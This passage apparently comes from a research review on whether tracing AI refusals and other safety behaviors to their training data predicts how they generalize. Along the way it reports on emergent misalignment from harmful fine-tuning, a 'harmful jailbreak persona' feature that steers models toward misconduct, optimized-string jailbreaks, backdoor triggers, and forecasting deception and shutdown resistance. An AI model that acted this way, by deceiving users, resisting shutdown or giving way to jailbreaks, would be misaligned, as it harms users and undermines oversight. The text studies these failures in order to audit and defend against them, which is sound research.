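| Replies rewritten to be safer | 85.9% | 83.8% | 84.4% |
| Replies rewritten to be less safe | 41.6% | 58.4% | 63.1% |

Deleting the top-ranked examples gave the same result as deleting the bottom-ranked ones. If the scores had predicted the effects of retraining, the first deletion would have made the model less safe and the second would have made it safer. Doubling the weight of the top-ranked examples lowered safety slightly when it should have raised it, though differences of a few points could be noise.

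The main experiments tested whether models decline to answer questions nobody can answer, and the results were similar in four models from different families. Deleting training examples or raising their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and trying other weights didn't help. Rewriting the replies in the examples changed the behavior strongly in the intended direction, and rewriting influential examples usually had a larger effect than rewriting random ones.

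The success of rewriting shows that the top-ranked prompts are good places to change the model, but not that the model learned to refuse from them. Luo and colleagues point out that a rewritten reply has a different gradient from the original, so its effect can't confirm what the attribution score predicted about the original. The advantage over rewriting random replies also varied with the test. On the harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, another test set, rewriting random replies to be less safe lowered the model's score from 79.2 to 34.6 percent, while rewriting the top-ranked ones lowered it to 33.4 percent.

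### Filtering real training data

Attribution has had clearer successes with large sets of real data, where it only has to pick out a group of examples. In one, Goodfire edited OLMo 2's preference data, which made the model less likely to comply with harmful requests that included formatting instructions. Xiao and Aranguri also compared their trait direction with a gradient method and with a judge model that rated toxicity. All three methods reduced the behavior. The trait direction reduced it most overall, but the other two reduced it more when they removed the fewest pairs.

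Grouping the preference data by which language model wrote the replies was even simpler and worked better. Twenty models had written them. Dropping everything from the four models that the trait direction linked most strongly to the harmful behavior cut that behavior by 84 percent, more than removing or relabeling individual pairs had, with no loss on a test of math problems. Retraining therefore supports the origin claim that the behavior came largely from these four models' replies, and a developer can act on that claim. It does not establish whether the replies were varied or formulaic.

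Reddy and colleagues filtered Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples. They removed the 20 percent whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe replies from a separate safety dataset, then trained three small models on the rest. They tested the models with a jailbreak that adds an optimized string of characters to a harmful request. The table gives the jailbreak's success rate, averaged over three training runs.

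| Model | All the data | Filtered by a judge model | Filtered by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 48% | 47% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Gradient filtering also beat random removal. Filtering with a judge model made little difference here, although it had worked best for risky financial advice, probably because the harmful part of Tulu 3 looks innocent. Reddy and colleagues found that the removed examples included a disproportionate number of failed code executions and arithmetic problems told as stories. They call these patterns "suggestive rather than established" because they didn't test them separately, for instance by removing only the examples with failed code and retraining. The evidence therefore supports a claim about the removed examples as a group, but not yet the claim that failed code makes models less safe.

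### Agreement between methods and between models

Different kinds of attribution method seldom agree on which examples matter, so an auditor can seldom use agreement between them to gain confidence in the results without retraining. Schoenegger and Roth found a negligible rank correlation between gradient methods and text embeddings.

They also ran a more lenient test of how well one method's scores could predict which of two training examples another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only for methods of the same kind. Among methods of different kinds, only shared words and text embeddings predicted each other with more than 65 percent accuracy. Even these figures may overstate how well the methods agree, because the test fits the relationship separately for each query and would count an exactly reversed ranking as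 predictable.

Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods can perform equally well in practice if they agree on enough of these pairwise comparisons, even when their full rankings differ. That helps someone who only wants to filter data, but it could be a problem for an auditor. Two methods could pass the same retraining test while ranking different texts highest, and those texts might suggest different origins for the behavior.

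In their closer look at individual examples, gradient, activation and embedding methods often placed safety refusals close to examples in which a model states its knowledge cutoff date. The subjects are unrelated, but a likely connection is that in both the model states a limit on what it can do. An auditor tracing a refusal might find such examples ranked near the top, and agreement among the three kinds of method would then be falsely reassuring.

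Rankings also vary between models. Paulo and colleagues found that, for automotive advice, the rankings from most pairs of models had correlations of 0.3 to 0.6. For career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. Rankings from separate training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation in training explains only part of the difference between models. Filtering OLMo's data with other models' scores generally had a smaller effect on misalignment than filtering it with OLMo's own scores.

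Reddy and colleagues had more success using one model's scores to filter data for others. They computed all their gradients on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the filtered data helped models from three families. The tasks were different, though. Picking out a suspicious fifth of a very mixed collection may depend on broad features that many models share, while ranking thousands of equally bad pieces of advice may depend on what a particular model has already learned. It would therefore be risky for an auditor to compute scores on a small model and treat the top examples as the origin of a larger model's refusal.

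### Reinforcement learning

Almost all of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset from which to remove an example, because removing one of the model's early replies would change the model and therefore its later replies. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), which uses attribution to filter out replies with faulty reasoning, says that "a critical gap remains" in applying attribution to reinforcement learning.

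*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) examined the gap by planting a cause and trying to find it. A small Qwen model received a bonus reward for some replies that contained the nonsense word "QZXBT". A few supervised examples had already taught it to link that word with "frobnitz". The bonus applied only during the first 200 of 1,000 training steps. A good attribution method should trace the finished model's use of "QZXBT" to the replies that earned the bonus.

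The top of each attribution method's ranking contained more than four times as many of those replies as chance would give. But ranking the training steps by the size of their gradients, with no reference to "QZXBT", did nearly as well, and in two of three runs it matched or beat the best attribution method.

In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to a prompt, and training reinforces those that earn more reward than the group's average. If every reply earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. The bonus made rewards differ, so steps with a bonus tended to have large gradients. The methods had therefore mostly found the steps where the model was learning anything at all, and within the early period none of them did noticeably better than random choice.

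Nautiyal then scored individual new replies written by a saved copy of each model, correcting for fluency. The chance that a reply containing the word outranked one without it was 49, 62 and 63 percent in the three runs. Repeating the test on the second model with another set of new replies gave 53 percent, so even the runs that looked successful weren't reliable.

The objection that attribution finds only correlations is strong here. The planted replies caused the behavior. In a closely matched experiment, retraining without them reduced the behavior by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of other replies had no effect. But the scores largely reflected something that accompanied the planted replies.

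Nautiyal tested only one artificial word in one small model, and did find a more promising signal in the gradients of the word itself than in those of the whole reply. Real behaviors may be harder to trace. Nautiyal cites work by Blank and colleagues, who found sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, spread so widely through a preference dataset that they couldn't filter it out without discarding much of the data.

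### Claims the record supports

The evidence supports saying that a particular model's behavior depends on a group of training examples when someone has retrained that model without them and compared the result with removing examples at random. For example, OLMo 2 7B gives 63 percent fewer harmful answers of this kind when it is retrained without these 30,000 preference pairs. Dai and colleagues' finding that small language models depend on certain indirect evidence for grammar also has this support. There is much less evidence for a claim that a refusal came from the ten texts with the highest attribution scores, especially if the scores come from a single method or another model, or if reinforcement learning shaped the refusal.

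A failed retraining test is harder to interpret than a successful one. If the refusal survives the removal of the top-ranked data, the scores may have been wrong, or the remaining data, such as near-copies of the removed examples, may have taught the same thing. Adding the removed data to a training set that doesn't produce refusals would help distinguish these explanations. Few researchers have done this, and none of the language models retrained in these experiments had more than 14 billion parameters. For a much larger chatbot, usually only the developer has the data and computing power to repeat even one stage of training, so an outside auditor would have to rely on scores that nobody has checked.

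## Does the origin reveal the mechanism?

Even if retraining has confirmed that a model's refusals depend on a varied set of training examples, it has not shown what the model computes when it refuses. This internal computation, the behavior's mechanism, determines how the model will treat a request unlike any in its training data. The fourth premise of the argument from origin is that the model now uses the rule such data would teach.

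### Two models with the same origin

Suppose a developer collects harmful requests on thousands of subjects, along with some harmless ones, and trains two copies of a model to refuse only the harmful requests. By accident, all the harmful requests are unfriendly and all the harmless ones are friendly. One copy learns to detect harm and the other learns to detect tone. Both behave the same on requests like those in the collection. But the copy that detects harm refuses a polite request for help forging a prescription and answers a rude demand for a pancake recipe, while the copy that detects tone does the opposite.

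A model with two weights shows that attribution can't tell them apart either. Let *h* be 1 if a request is harmful and *t* be 1 if it is unfriendly, with 0 otherwise, and let the model refuse when the following score is positive:

$$s = w_h\,h + w_t\,t - 2$$

In the training data, *h* and *t* are always equal, so the loss depends only on the sum of their weights, and each training step changes both weights by the same amount. The difference between the weights therefore stays the same throughout training. If the harm detector starts with weights (2, −2), the tone detector starts with (−2, 2), and training adds 2 to every weight, the detectors finish at (4, 0) and (0, 4).

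| Request | Harm detector | Tone detector |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and unfriendly (in the training data) | 2, refuses | 2, refuses |
| Harmless and friendly (in the training data) | −2, complies | −2, complies |
| Harmful and friendly | 2, refuses | −2, complies |
| Harmless and unfriendly | −2, complies | 2, refuses |

The two entries of every training gradient are equal, and their size depends only on the sum of the weights, which is 4 in both models. Influence scores therefore rank the training examples in the same order for both models, with or without a curvature correction. The rankings match even when the query is a refusal of the polite harmful request, on which the models disagree.

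*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case of this kind. The researchers trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Each training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. All 270 models correctly classified at least 99 percent of new strings of these two types. On strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers in the wrong order, some models followed the nesting rule and others the counting rule. A few went by the first bracket alone, although that rule would have failed on half of the incorrect strings in training. Which rule a model followed depended on its number of layers, a setting that keeps its parameters small, and the random seed.

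The models' internals could reveal which rule a given model had learned, but the training data could not. Some models had attention heads (components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one) that tracked where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Models whose heads did this on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. However, the heads were only loosely linked to the mechanism behind the rule. When the researchers forced all the heads to spread their attention evenly, models with the most common type of tracking head got better at applying the nesting rule, so those heads had been interfering with it.

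Brackets are very different from refusals, but models do learn to refuse in response to cues that merely accompany harm. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) found that refusal in eight models depends partly on words that carry no part of the request. Xue and colleagues removed the harm from harmful training prompts and examined a model's activations. The harmless questions the model refused lay closer to the cleaned prompts than the questions it answered did.

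### Repetitive text and a general copying mechanism

The two detectors show that varied data can leave a model with a crude rule. The opposite can also happen, and the best evidence comes from work on a mechanism researchers already understood well.

An induction head is an attention head that continues patterns. If a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, the head raises the probability of B. Because this works for almost any pair of tokens, a model with such a head can read an invented name once and complete it the next time. Researchers have long suspected that induction heads underlie much of in-context learning, a model's ability to use what it read earlier in a text.

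Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced these heads to training data by changing two parts of the influence function. In place of the loss on a query, they used a measure *f<sub>h</sub>* of how strongly the head *h* itself promotes the correct next token in random sequences that repeat. They also computed every gradient, and the curvature, only for the head's own parameters *θ<sub>h</sub>*:

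$$\text{score}_h(z) = -\,\nabla_{\theta_h} f_h^{\top}\; H_h^{-1}\; \nabla_{\theta_h} L(z)$$

The minus sign appears because *f<sub>h</sub>* should rise, whereas the loss on a query should fall. A high score predicts that training on the text *z* builds up this head, whatever else it does to the model.

They applied the method to four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, scoring roughly a million text samples from the stretch of training in which the heads form. They then repeated that stretch, ignoring the gradients of the highest-scoring samples (at most 10 percent of the total) in some runs and inserting extra copies of those samples in others. Ignoring the samples delayed or weakened the heads, and adding copies made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had almost no effect.

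Much of the highest-scoring text looks like junk. It includes LaTeX source, XML files full of encoded data, program code, database rows, and one sample of "Aczg" repeated over and over. Yet this text helped build a general ability, because when the researchers changed the amount of it, the models' in-context learning on ordinary Wikipedia articles changed too. They measured in-context learning by how much better the models predicted the 500th token of a passage than the first 50. Someone who inferred the mechanism from the top samples would probably have expected the models to learn to reproduce file formats.

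This is a counterexample to the idea that repetitive sources produce narrow behavior, but not a fully direct one, because the repetition is inside each sample, whereas a templated origin consists of samples that are near-copies of one another. XML and LaTeX have little in common except that both repeat themselves, so a head that had to predict both would do best by copying in general. In a further experiment, closer to a true template, Chen and colleagues had a language model extract about 900 patterns from the top samples and write programs to generate more text from them. Adding this text raised the heads' scores by about 10 to 16 percent in all four models. In the smallest model, up to 50,000 generated samples worked better than the same number of natural ones. At 100,000 the natural text did better, and they suggest that the generated text had run out of variety.

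A list of the top samples is also a poor description of where these heads came from. Models trained with and without those samples ended up with heads of similar strength, and the heads kept developing even when the researchers ignored a random 95 percent of the samples. The repetitive text affected how fast the mechanism formed, but apparently almost any large body of text would have produced it eventually.

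The score used to trace data back from one head leaves out text that affects the head indirectly, by changing other heads that feed into it. In the largest of the four models, some heads weakened sharply after a change to the data while others grew stronger, perhaps because they had taken over the same function. More importantly for refusals, Chen, Luo and Pan knew what induction heads compute before they looked at any training data, and they needed that knowledge to write down *f<sub>h</sub>*. The method is therefore much less help to an auditor who starts with the data and wants to infer the mechanism.

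### Personas and texts about villains

Emergent misalignment is a harder case because nobody has fully explained its mechanism. One theory is that a model learns to represent many kinds of character during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens the malicious ones. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) tested this theory and then looked for the texts responsible for the misalignment.

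The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's activations into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Many of these features have a recognizable meaning, such as sarcasm or a request for medical advice. The researchers fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared their features with those of models fine-tuned on good advice. In the models trained on harmful advice, features for manipulation, mockery, role-play and "uncensored" personas were more active, and features for refusal and for being an assistant were less active.

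To find out whether such features control misconduct, they added the features to the activations of well-behaved models, which is called steering. About a fifth of the 126 features they picked caused misaligned answers. One of them, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, made 62 percent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning on bad advice. Randomly chosen features from the same lists almost never caused misaligned answers. Steering also reduced misalignment in a misaligned Llama model, where strengthening a feature for the assistant role cut misaligned answers from 23 percent to under 2 percent.

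This is strong evidence about mechanism, and none of it came from training data. It also suggests that the same misconduct can have several mechanisms. In Qwen and Gemma 2, suppressing the features that best induced misalignment did not reliably remove it from misaligned models. Vetter and colleagues think suppression works best when it targets the feature driving that model's misconduct.

They next ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated 23 of the features that had caused misalignment. The top documents included fan pages about fictional villains, stories of domination and control, sarcastic political blogs, and first-person accounts of abuse. These themes fit the view of Grosse and colleagues that an assistant talking like a dangerous AI is imitating descriptions it has read. But a survivor's account of abuse and a villain's speech can activate the same feature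 and still teach a model very different things, so the ranking alone doesn't show what a model would learn from these documents.

Vetter and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models on the documents. They matched each document with a suitable user request and had GPT-4o-mini clean up the text without changing its content or tone. For comparison, they had GPT-4o-mini write new exchanges between a user and an assistant that took only their subject matter from the documents, and repeated this with randomly chosen documents. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after training on 1,000 examples at the same learning rate.

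| Training examples | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents, cleaned up | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Synthetic dialogues based on those documents | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| Synthetic dialogues based on random documents | 3.8% | 4.0% |

The 4.6 percent was the highest rate from any human-written set, and 32 percent of that model's answers were incoherent. The synthetic dialogues left Gemma 3 mostly coherent. They also affected Gemma 2, which reached 10.8 percent at a lower learning rate with dialogues based on the documents selected using Gemma 3's feature. Each rate comes from only 240 answers, so single comparisons are uncertain. Pooled over models and learning rates, though, the odds of a misaligned answer were about 2.3 times as high with dialogues based on the selected documents as with those based on random ones.

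The subject matter of the documents therefore had some effect, but little until a language model had turned it into dialogue. The researchers can't say whether the dialogue format or the model-written style was responsible. They suggest that fine-tuning links the assistant role to a persona the model already has, so the synthetic examples only need to identify that persona. If that is right, the behavior has two origins, one for the persona and one for its link to the assistant role, and describing the villain stories covers only one.

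It may not cover even that one. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what text these models were pretrained on, so the million documents are a stand-in taken from an open collection. Ranking documents by how strongly they activate a feature also shows only correlation. A page about a villain may activate the persona feature because the model learned the feature from such pages, or because it learned the feature elsewhere and the feature also responds to villains. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Settling the question would require adding or removing such documents during pretraining, which the team couldn't afford to do.

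### A simplified model of refusal

Habibi and colleagues tried to connect training examples with the mechanism of a safety behavior directly. Since nobody has a complete account of how a language model decides to refuse, they built a simple approximation of the decision in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and traced training data to that. They took features from a sparse autoencoder on one layer of the model and kept 75 whose average activity differed between harmful and harmless prompts. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts the log-probability of "I can't" from those features:

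$$W = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}\,X^{\top}Y$$

*X* holds the activity of each feature on each of several thousand prompts, *Y* holds the log-probabilities, and the constant *λ* keeps the weights from growing too large. Habibi and colleagues call the weights *W* a symbolic policy. A positive weight means the feature predicts refusal.

For each of 200 training examples, half refusals and half helpful answers, they calculated how one training step would change the weights. A step can change how the model represents prompts, or how inclined it is to refuse prompts that it represents in the same way. For a feature that responds to requests to characterize religious or ethnic groups, refusals and helpful answers changed the model's representation of prompts by similar amounts, but refusals had a larger effect on its inclination to refuse.

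Single examples often affected features unrelated to their subject. A refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, but it also pushed the feature for religious and ethnic groups toward refusal and a feature for copyright permission toward compliance. The example that most shifted the religious and ethnic feature toward refusal was a question about why someone might not speak English. If these estimates are right, sorting the examples behind a refusal by subject would give a misleading picture of what they changed, even if the list of examples were correct.

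That condition is doubtful because the regression approximates the model poorly. Its predictions of whether the model would refuse new prompts were 64 to 70 percent accurate. On the mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it was only 1.6 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. Some weights are also artifacts. In five of the six regressions, the feature with the largest positive weight was, taken alone, associated with compliance. The regression apparently used it to offset other features. Habibi and colleagues say their attributions apply to the symbolic policy, not the full model.

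They used interventions on the model to choose which layer to study, but the weights are correlational, so a feature could have a large weight because it drives refusal or because it tends to be active when something else drives refusal. The refusal experiments did not include steering like that of Vetter and colleagues, who switched single features on or off to test whether the behavior depended on them.

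A retraining experiment tested the effect of the training data. After reviewers removed examples whose main effects fell on the wrong features, the retrained model's accuracy on 200 test prompts was 84 percent, compared with 79.5 percent for a model trained on the full set. Most of the gain came from fewer false refusals. But the experiment included only one run of each version and no control in which examples were removed at random.

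### When origin narrows the possibilities

Defenders of the argument can reply that origin is useful even if it doesn't identify a mechanism, as long as it makes some mechanisms much less likely than others. This reply has some merit. Chen and colleagues cite work by Qin and colleagues showing that the diversity and complexity of training data affect whether a model adopts a shortcut or a systematic rule. Random variation between training runs may also matter less for models of ordinary text than it did for the bracket classifiers. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four small language models trained in the same way from different random seeds and finds that they have very similar large-scale internal structure. This is some evidence that data constrains mechanism, although models can share most of their structure and still differ on the rare inputs where two rules give different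 outputs.

Another reply is that influence contains information about mechanism. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, used influence to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker trains into a model. An image classifier with a backdoor may answer "airplane" both for a real airplane and for any picture with a small checkerboard in it. To distinguish these cases, they made many small random changes to the model's parameters and recorded how the loss on each input changed. The losses on a real airplane and on trusted pictures tend to rise and fall together. The loss on a picture with the checkerboard follows them much less closely, because the answer depends on different parts of the network. In language models, the method scored a backdoored input as more suspicious than a clean one at least 98 percent of the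 time.

Agreement between gradients can therefore be a sign of shared mechanism, contrary to the objection that it never is. But this method compares inputs with one another inside the finished model and uses no training data. An auditor who already has an unfamiliar request can use it to check whether the model is handling that request in the usual way, but can't use it to predict in advance what the model will do, or to infer the model's rule from a description of its data sources. The method may also work less well on a tone detector than on a backdoor, because a tone detector handles ordinary and strange requests with the same computation. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to use parameters that barely affect ordinary behavior, or someone would notice it.

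Knowing the data origin of a safety behavior can rule out any mechanism that would have failed on the training data. How much it rules out depends on whether the data contains cases where the plausible mechanisms disagree, and even broad data may not contain them. For example, harmful requests on ten thousand subjects don't rule out a mechanism that only detects unfriendly tone if all the requests are unfriendly.

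Suppose the developer in the thought experiment adds unfriendly but harmless requests, with helpful answers, to the training data. A model that refuses on tone alone would get these wrong, so training lowers its weight on tone. Xue and colleagues used their cleaned prompts in much the same way. But a model can fit the new examples without basing its refusals on harm alone. With weights of 1 for harm and 1.5 for tone, a request that is both harmful and unfriendly scores 0.5, so the model refuses it. An unfriendly harmless request scores −0.5 and a polite harmful one scores −1, so the model complies with both. This model fits all the training data but still helps the polite forger.

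Only polite harmful requests, paired with refusals, would rule out a model that refuses based on tone. If an auditor found a good number of them in the training data and confirmed that the model refuses them, the auditor could reasonably set aside tone as the explanation. But the auditor would have to think of tone first, then repeat the check for every other cue that might have accompanied harm in the data, such as a request's length, its language, or the presence of a system prompt.

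## Evidence that would let an origin claim support an alignment conclusion

An auditor can't use a ranking of training texts to predict how a refusal will generalize unless other evidence supports each premise of the argument from origin. The table lists five kinds of additional evidence, the premise each one supports, and a result that would count against the claim.

| Addition | Premise it supports | Result that would count against the claim |
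|---|---|---|
| Removing whole groups of data and retraining | Attribution finds the data that the behavior depends on | Removing random or similarly worded texts has the same effect |
| Repeating the attribution with other methods and queries | Auditors can sort sources into broad and templated ones | The label changes with the method |
| Swapping templated sources for broad ones of equal length | Broad and templated data teach rules that carry over differently | The behavior carries over no further after the swap |
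| Checking the model's internal features | The model now uses the rule that such data would teach | Different features drive the behavior in new cases |
| Writing down a prediction before testing | All four together | A prediction made without the origin does as well |

### What each addition involves

When an auditor removes only one of several near-identical texts, the remaining copies mask its influence, so the auditor should remove the whole group. As controls, the auditor should separately remove random texts and texts that share words with the query, as in the grammar experiment by Dai and colleagues, who repeated each comparison from five random starting points.

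A simple test of direction needs at least five runs to pass the usual 5 percent threshold. If the attributed group mattered no more than the random one, each run would be equally likely to favor either, and all *n* runs would favor the attributed group with probability (1/2)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 1 in 8 for three runs and 1 in 32 for five.

Results can vary widely between training runs. Nautiyal trained a model three times with identical settings, and the resulting models used the planted nonsense word on 100, 40 and 70 percent of the test prompts. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that attribution should predict how data changes the distribution of results across runs, because some examples change it drastically without necessarily changing the average. *f-INE* (2025) uses a hypothesis test to distinguish influence from this randomness.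 Its scores varied 64 percent less across three runs than those of LESS, another attribution method, though stable scores can still be wrong.

Different kinds of attribution method rank data too differently for an auditor to expect matching rankings. It is more reasonable to require that the methods lead to the same label, broad or templated. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim, so the auditor should choose the methods in advance.

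The query needs the same treatment. When Habibi and colleagues traced refusals, the rankings from two sets of harmful prompts correlated at 0.86. Their correlations with the ranking from a set that included harmless prompts were only 0.63 to 0.72.

Agreement cannot replace retraining. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, uses retraining to test whether the data affects behavior, and treats the kinds of data that attribution favors as supporting evidence. Its comparison of attribution methods gave different results on the two tests.

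Researchers can test whether broad data would have taught a better rule by replacing the templated sources with it and retraining. The replacement needs the same number of tokens as the original, because longer replies give a model more to learn from. Suppose one template supplies 2,000 refusals of 15 tokens each, or 30,000 tokens. Explanations of 120 tokens would reach that total after 250 requests, so the model would see fewer kinds of harmful request. Short, varied replies could cover all 2,000 requests but would have little room for reasons. Training a model on each kind of replacement would help separate the effect of reasons from the effect of variety.

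Another run should replace the old template with a new one, since Luo and colleagues found that rewriting replies can strongly change refusal even when deleting the same examples does not. The experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* are similar forward tests, but their datasets were not matched token for token.

The auditor looks for internal features whose suppression stops the model from refusing familiar requests, then suppresses the same features on unfamiliar ones. If the model stops refusing those too, the same mechanism probably produces both sets of refusals. The unfamiliar requests must include cases where plausible mechanisms would lead to different behavior, such as polite harmful requests.

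The auditor should suppress features, not just observe which ones are active, because Vetter and colleagues found that the features whose activity fine-tuning had changed most were not the most effective ones for steering. The auditor should also suppress randomly chosen features as a control.

Before anyone runs the new tests, the auditor writes down a prediction of where the refusal will hold and where it will fail, with probabilities. The auditor also records the rule for calling an origin broad and which results would count as inconclusive. Nautiyal had decided in advance to treat any result with a confidence interval wider than 0.15 as inconclusive. One run had an interval 0.152 wide, so its result already counted as inconclusive before a fresh set of replies failed to reproduce it.

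### Improving on direct tests

All this work is worthwhile for prediction only if knowing the origin improves on what an auditor can learn by testing the behavior directly. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, show how high that bar may be. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured the same conduct in others. Across many training settings, the rate in the training domain and the rate in a new one followed approximately

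$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes 1. If *α* were −0.5 and *β* were 0.8, a model that misbehaved 50 percent of the time in the training domain would misbehave 31 percent of the time in the new one, and one that misbehaved 84 percent of the time would do so 62 percent of the time.

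In each of 14 pairs of domains, a single line fitted to all five models explained at least 90 percent of the variation. Predictions were less accurate for a model left out of the fit, with a median R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for sycophancy. These lines describe misbehavior taught by fine-tuning, and refusals may not follow them. If refusals do, a few ordinary tests would predict most of how they generalize, and knowing the data origin would add little.

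The same experiments show a limit of origin claims. Mukherjee and colleagues used the same data to train either only the first three layers of a model or only the last three. Unsafe conduct generally spread less, as measured by the slope *β*, when they trained the last three, and this held for all ten pairs of domains with unsafe answers. An auditor could detect this difference by testing the models but not by describing their data.

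Direct tests have a weakness too, because a model can pass one unfamiliar test and fail another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then gave them seven tests unlike the training data. One model averaged 86.0 percent on one test and 49.7 percent on another, where guessing would give 50. The researchers also predicted each test score from performance on familiar data and compared the prediction errors across tests. For some pairs of tests these errors rose and fell together, for others they moved in opposite directions, and the pattern changed with the model. Data origin could be useful if it explained some of these prediction errors.

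The grammar experiment suggests how this might work. Dai and colleagues found that their models judged 82 percent of sentence pairs involving "only" correctly, but removing the indirect evidence lowered the score by 42 points more than removing random sentences did. They suggest that such an ability may be fragile even when the score is good. Nobody has yet tested whether it fails on new kinds of sentences.

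A prediction based on data can get the direction of a change right and still be less accurate than predicting no change. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicted how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers after training on two sets of harmless instructions. The predictions were 52.1 and 47.25 percent, and the actual rates were 44.85 and 41.85 percent, up from 40.75 percent before training. The method beat a random baseline and correctly predicted which dataset would raise the rate more. But its errors were 7.25 and 5.4 points, while a prediction of no change would have been off by 4.1 and 1.1.

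### A study across many behaviors

No published study appears to have measured the data origin and generalization of many safety behaviors and correlated the two. In the closest study, *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues tried to predict which kinds of misbehavior a dataset would cause before training on it. They tested 17 models and 32 datasets, using multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and resisting shutdown. One language model read each dataset and wrote a report, and another rated how coherently the data pushed toward each kind of misbehavior. A dataset's highest rating correlated at 0.79 with the number of kinds of misbehavior that increased after training.

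That is a strong result for reading data, but it doesn't test attribution, because the researchers already knew which data they had used. The behaviors were also failures rather than safety behaviors, and the rating measured how strongly a dataset encouraged misconduct, not how varied its texts were.

Chen and colleagues also tested how much each signal added to their forecaster, which combined the highest rating, the rating for the particular misbehavior, how often that misbehavior emerged in other training runs, and how often the model showed it before training. On stronger models and new datasets, the forecaster's AUC was 0.80, where guessing would give 0.5. Leaving out the frequency in other runs, which can be measured without reading the new dataset, lowered the AUC on the training cases by 0.09. Leaving out the highest rating lowered it by only 0.012, but that understates the value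 of reading the data, because the forecaster still had the rating for the particular misbehavior, which correlated with the highest rating at 0.97.

Language models given the behavior of weaker models trained on the same dataset reached an AUC of only 0.72 to 0.76. Predictions from reading the data can therefore be as accurate as predictions from how related models turned out, although the better forecaster had the advantage of being fitted to past results.

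A study of safety behaviors could borrow from both designs. It would need behaviors from different families, such as refusing to help with forgery, accepting shutdown and admitting uncertainty. One team would trace each behavior to its sources in the training data, confirm those sources by removing them, and rate the behavior's origin on shared wording, variety, concentration and the presence of reasons. This team would not see any test results. A second team would test each behavior in familiar situations and in ten unfamiliar ones. Scores from the familiar situations and five of the unfamiliar ones would be the direct tests, and scores from the other five would be the outcome. Researchers would then check whether the origin ratings explained differences in the outcome that the direct tests did not.

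Studies should measure how models behave in realistic tasks, because multiple-choice results may not carry over. When Chen and colleagues used their signals to filter real training data, the resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit was unclear in open-ended conversations.

The number of behaviors needed depends on the size of the correlation *r*. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the 5 percent threshold, the number is about

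$$n = \left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{artanh} r}\right)^2 + 3 + k$$

where *k* is the number of other measures controlled for. A correlation of 0.4 with no controls requires 47 behaviors. Controlling for direct tests replaces *r* with the partial correlation

$$r_{\text{partial}} = \frac{r_{oc}-r_{ot}\,r_{ct}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ot}^2)(1-r_{ct}^2)}}$$

where *o* is origin, *c* is carry-over and *t* is the direct test score, combined into one number. Suppose origin correlates with carry-over at 0.4, and the direct tests correlate with it at 0.7.

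| Correlation between origin and direct tests | Partial correlation | Behaviors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 24 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 56 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 233 |

The first row is unlikely. If a broad origin makes a behavior more robust, that robustness should also show up in the direct tests, so the two measures will overlap and the study will probably need more than 47 behaviors. Related behaviors also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Sixty behaviors in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, provide roughly as much evidence as 60/(1 + 4×0.5) = 20 independent behaviors.

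### Updating on a broad origin

Suppose such a study found a broad origin for 70 percent of behaviors that carry over and 40 percent of those that don't. These figures are invented. An auditor who starts with even odds and then learns that a refusal has a broad origin should raise the probability that it carries over to

$$\frac{0.7\times0.5}{0.7\times0.5+0.4\times0.5}\approx 0.64$$

Learning that the behavior has a templated origin would lower the probability to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6), or 33 percent. Both updates assume that the label is correct. If 30 percent of labels are wrong, the auditor will see the label "broad" for 58 percent of behaviors that carry over and 46 percent of those that don't. Seeing that label then raises the probability only to 56 percent.

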